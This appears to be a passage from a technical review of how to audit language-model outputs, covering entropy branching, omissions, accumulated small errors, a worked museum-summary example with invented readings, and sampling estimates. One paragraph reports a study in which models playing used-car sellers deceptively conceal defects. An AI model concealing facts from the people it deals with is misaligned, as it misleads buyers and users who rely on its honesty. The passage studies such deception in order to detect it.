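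Concentrating the samples on uncertain tokens can help. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model branch into several continuations only where its entropy is high and the most likely next token attends strongly to some earlier token. The attention condition is meant to exclude words such as "the", which can have high entropy just because the sentence could take several forms. Both cut-offs are at the 80th percentile.

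When Qwen2.5-7B produced 20 finished answers per problem by branching at high-entropy positions, it found at least one correct answer to 83.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 80.6 per cent for 20 independent samples. Branching at random positions did significantly worse than branching at high-entropy ones. This is one of the few direct comparisons with random selection, and it supports using entropy to decide where to resample.

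Branching did not always help, however. The 14-billion-parameter model solved fewer MATH-500 problems with branching (85.6 per cent) than with independent samples (88.4 per cent). Wei and colleagues also used the spread of the final answers to predict errors. Branching raised the AUROC of these predictions from 0.806 to 0.840 for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, but lowered it from 0.672 to 0.636 for the 32-billion-parameter model on the main GPQA set of science questions.

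### Confident errors and omissions

An auditor who reads only uncertain tokens will miss errors the model makes with confidence. How many errors this misses can depend on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured the average entropy of answers by Gemma-4-31B to questions that include images. When the model answered directly or worked through the OpenCode system, the wrong answers included a group of long answers with low entropy. With another system, ZeroClaw, wrong answers had higher entropy than correct ones. An auditor who set a cut-off with ZeroClaw could miss many errors after switching to OpenCode.

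Omissions are harder to find because the missing information has no token. Sometimes an ordinary token marks the place where the model could have included it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from school word problems solved by a small Llama model:

| Token the model wrote | What its solution then left out | Alternative that led to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A comma after "There are 4 friends" | The birthday host | "invited" |
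| A full stop after "$20 to copy" | The ten copies of the manuscript | "one" |
| "The" at the start | The 24-week duration | "Each" |

The model already ranked the alternatives second or third. Weakening its preference for common tokens was enough to make it select them, and each solution then included the missing quantity. These examples don't show how often omissions begin this way, but they do show why reading the flagged token may not be enough. A comma after "There are 4 friends" is not an error, so the auditor has to compare the finished solution with the question.

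If a model deliberately leaves something out, the decision may appear in its reasoning. In Merrill and Srivastava's used-car situation, the share of deceptive traces with a sudden rise in the deception rate ranged from 14.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B to 78.3 per cent for R1-Distill Llama-8B. Resampling could find these rises because the researchers had a list of the car's defects and could check whether the seller disclosed them. Without such a list, an auditor cannot count the continuations that omit something.

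### Harm spread over many tokens

Some properties give only a weak signal at each token and become clear only over the whole text. In the earlier example of a weak signal on each of 200 tokens, the average over all the tokens separated faulty texts from others almost perfectly, but the average over ten tokens chosen without regard to their scores would have an AUROC of only about 0.75. One such property is a slight bias towards one side of an argument, where no sentence is false and the auditor has to judge the balance of the whole text.

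Small losses of quality can also accumulate. Du and colleagues tested this on 1,758 mathematics and programming problems. They took the first half of a correct answer, let a smaller model write the next few tokens, and then had the 72-billion-parameter model finish. For comparison, the large model continued from the same point without interruption. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

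| Tokens written by the smaller model | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.86 | −0.71 | −0.18 |
| 16 | −2.19 | −1.37 | −0.22 |
| 32 | −4.53 | −2.43 | −0.55 |
| 64 | −9.44 | −4.68 | −1.50 |

The loss from one token by the smallest model is smaller than its standard error of 0.19 points, so it may be zero. Over 64 tokens, the loss is 9.44 points, or about 0.15 points per token. An auditor testing tokens one at a time could not realistically detect an average effect that small. If half of all continuations are correct, detecting it at two standard errors would take almost 900,000 continuations with the token and as many without it.

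The smallest model reproduces 92 to 95 per cent of the tokens in a correct answer, so over 64 tokens it should depart from the original three to five times. One or two of those departures may account for most of the loss in any given answer, so the experiment does not show that every token did a little harm. The model could also make further mistakes after departing, since it then continues from its own text. Either way, testing a single token at a fixed position would usually miss the problem, while checking the whole passage could reveal it.

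The same experiment offers a rare direct comparison of the computation needed with the outcome. When the smallest model wrote the entire second half, accuracy fell by 37.6 points. Du and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.195 between each problem's loss in accuracy and the share of words in its second half that needed a model of at least 14 billion parameters. An auditor therefore could not rely on that share to identify the answers that a weaker model would spoil.

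### A worked audit

Suppose a teacher gives a model a note about a museum visit. The note states that the tour starts at 10 on the second floor, that the guide is Ines Okafor, that 12 groups of 17 pupils are coming, and that the lift is closed all week. The teacher asks for a summary with the total number of visitors, and the model writes:

"The tour starts at 10 on the second floor. Ask for Ines Moreau. The 12 groups of 17 pupils make 214 visitors."

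The surname is wrong, the total should be 204, and the summary omits the closed lift, which matters to any pupil who cannot use the stairs. The table gives invented but plausible readings for five tokens from a 32-layer model. The last column shows how much the chance of the relevant fault changes when the model writes the token.

| Token | Fault | Entropy | Settling depth | Smallest model that predicts it | Change in the chance of the fault |
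|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop after "floor" | Lift omitted | 0.56 | 6 | 0.5 billion | 0.20 |
| "Ask" | None | 1.09 | 14 | None | 0 |
| "Ines" | None | 0.06 | 9 | 0.5 billion | 0 |
| "Moreau" | Wrong surname | 0.69 | 24 | None | 0.45 |
| "214" | Wrong total | 0.06 | 29 | None | 0.01 |

With Wang and colleagues' entropy cut-off of 0.672, "Ask" and "Moreau" are flagged. "Ask" is a false alarm, because the model was only choosing between "Ask", "Your" and "Meet". "Moreau" had a probability of 0.55 and "Okafor" 0.45, so the model could easily have produced either surname. The wrong total, "214", is not flagged, because its probability was 0.99 and the entropy there was below the cut-off.

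Settling depth flags only "214", because Chen and colleagues' rule counts a token in this model as deep only if it settles at layer 28 or later. The other tokens, including the wrong surname, settle earlier. The example assumes that a wrong total settles as late as a correct one. This may not be true, since Gupta and colleagues found that wrong recalled facts did not follow the same depth pattern as correct ones.

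Sufficient compute flags both "Moreau" and "214" because none of the other models reproduces these wrong tokens. They would copy "Okafor" from the note and might calculate 204. On faulty text, the measure can therefore work as a test of whether other models disagree. It also flags "Ask" if the other models would all have begun with "Your", and it would miss an error that all the models make, such as a common misconception. Du and colleagues mostly measured answers that had passed an automatic check, so their results do not show how well this test would work in practice.

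A probe trained to detect invented names would have a good chance of flagging "Moreau", especially if it read the end of the name. It would probably not flag the total unless its training included arithmetic errors. Forced answers help little here because the summary has no single final answer.

Resampling detects the wrong surname easily. Before "Moreau", 45 per cent of continuations name the right guide, and afterwards none do. Resampling barely detects the wrong total, because 99 per cent of continuations contained it even before it was written. Replacing "214" with "204" would show how much depends on that token, but the auditor would have to suspect an error before trying it.

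Resampling can also locate the omission. Suppose the model gives the full stop after "floor" a probability of 0.75 and a comma 0.25. The lift appears in 90 per cent of continuations after the comma ("…, but the lift is closed") and 10 per cent after the full stop. The chance that the model omits the lift then rises from 0.7 to 0.9 when it writes the full stop. But measuring this rise requires checking each continuation for the lift, so the auditor must already have found the omission.

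In this example, entropy and settling depth together flag both false statements and raise one false alarm. Checking every name and number against the note would also find both, without access to the model. None of the markers would reveal the omission to someone who had not read the note.

### Screening, inspection and a random sample

A practical audit can start by checking the whole text with markers that take little compute. Any auditor can mark names, numbers and words such as "not", and one with access to the model can also compute entropy and probe scores for every token. Flagging a sentence when any marker is high makes sense because the markers often pick out different tokens, but it means more reading. The auditor should set the cut-offs separately for each model and software setup, using texts with known errors.

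The auditor then reads each flagged sentence in context, checks its facts against a source and redoes its calculations. Resampling is worth the computation mainly when the auditor needs to know why something happened, for example which sentence led a model to conceal a defect. Even then, the auditor can begin by sampling a few continuations at a few dozen positions.

Neither step shows how many faults the screening missed. To estimate that, the auditor needs to inspect a random sample of the sentences that no marker flagged.

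Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 sentences. The markers flag 2,000, and the auditor finds 600 of them faulty. The auditor then reads 300 random sentences from the other 98,000 and finds three faulty, or 1 per cent. At that rate, the screening missed an estimated 980 faulty sentences and caught about 38 per cent of the total. With so few faults in the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 200 to 2,800 missed sentences, so the share caught could be from 17 to 75 per cent.

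Even if a sample of 300 sentences contained no faults, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would again mean 980 missed faults. Reading 3,000 sentences and finding 30 faults would narrow the interval to about 660 to 1,400 missed faults. The auditor can also use the faults in the sample to improve the screening. If most are confident arithmetic errors, for example, the auditor can add a program that recalculates every sum.

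An auditor who reads only selected tokens cannot find omissions or assess properties spread over a text, so these need a separate random sample of whole answers. For each answer, the auditor should read the request and any source, then list what a good answer must contain before reading the model's answer. In the museum example, the closed lift would be on that list. This takes longer than checking flagged tokens, so the sample will usually be small and its estimate imprecise.
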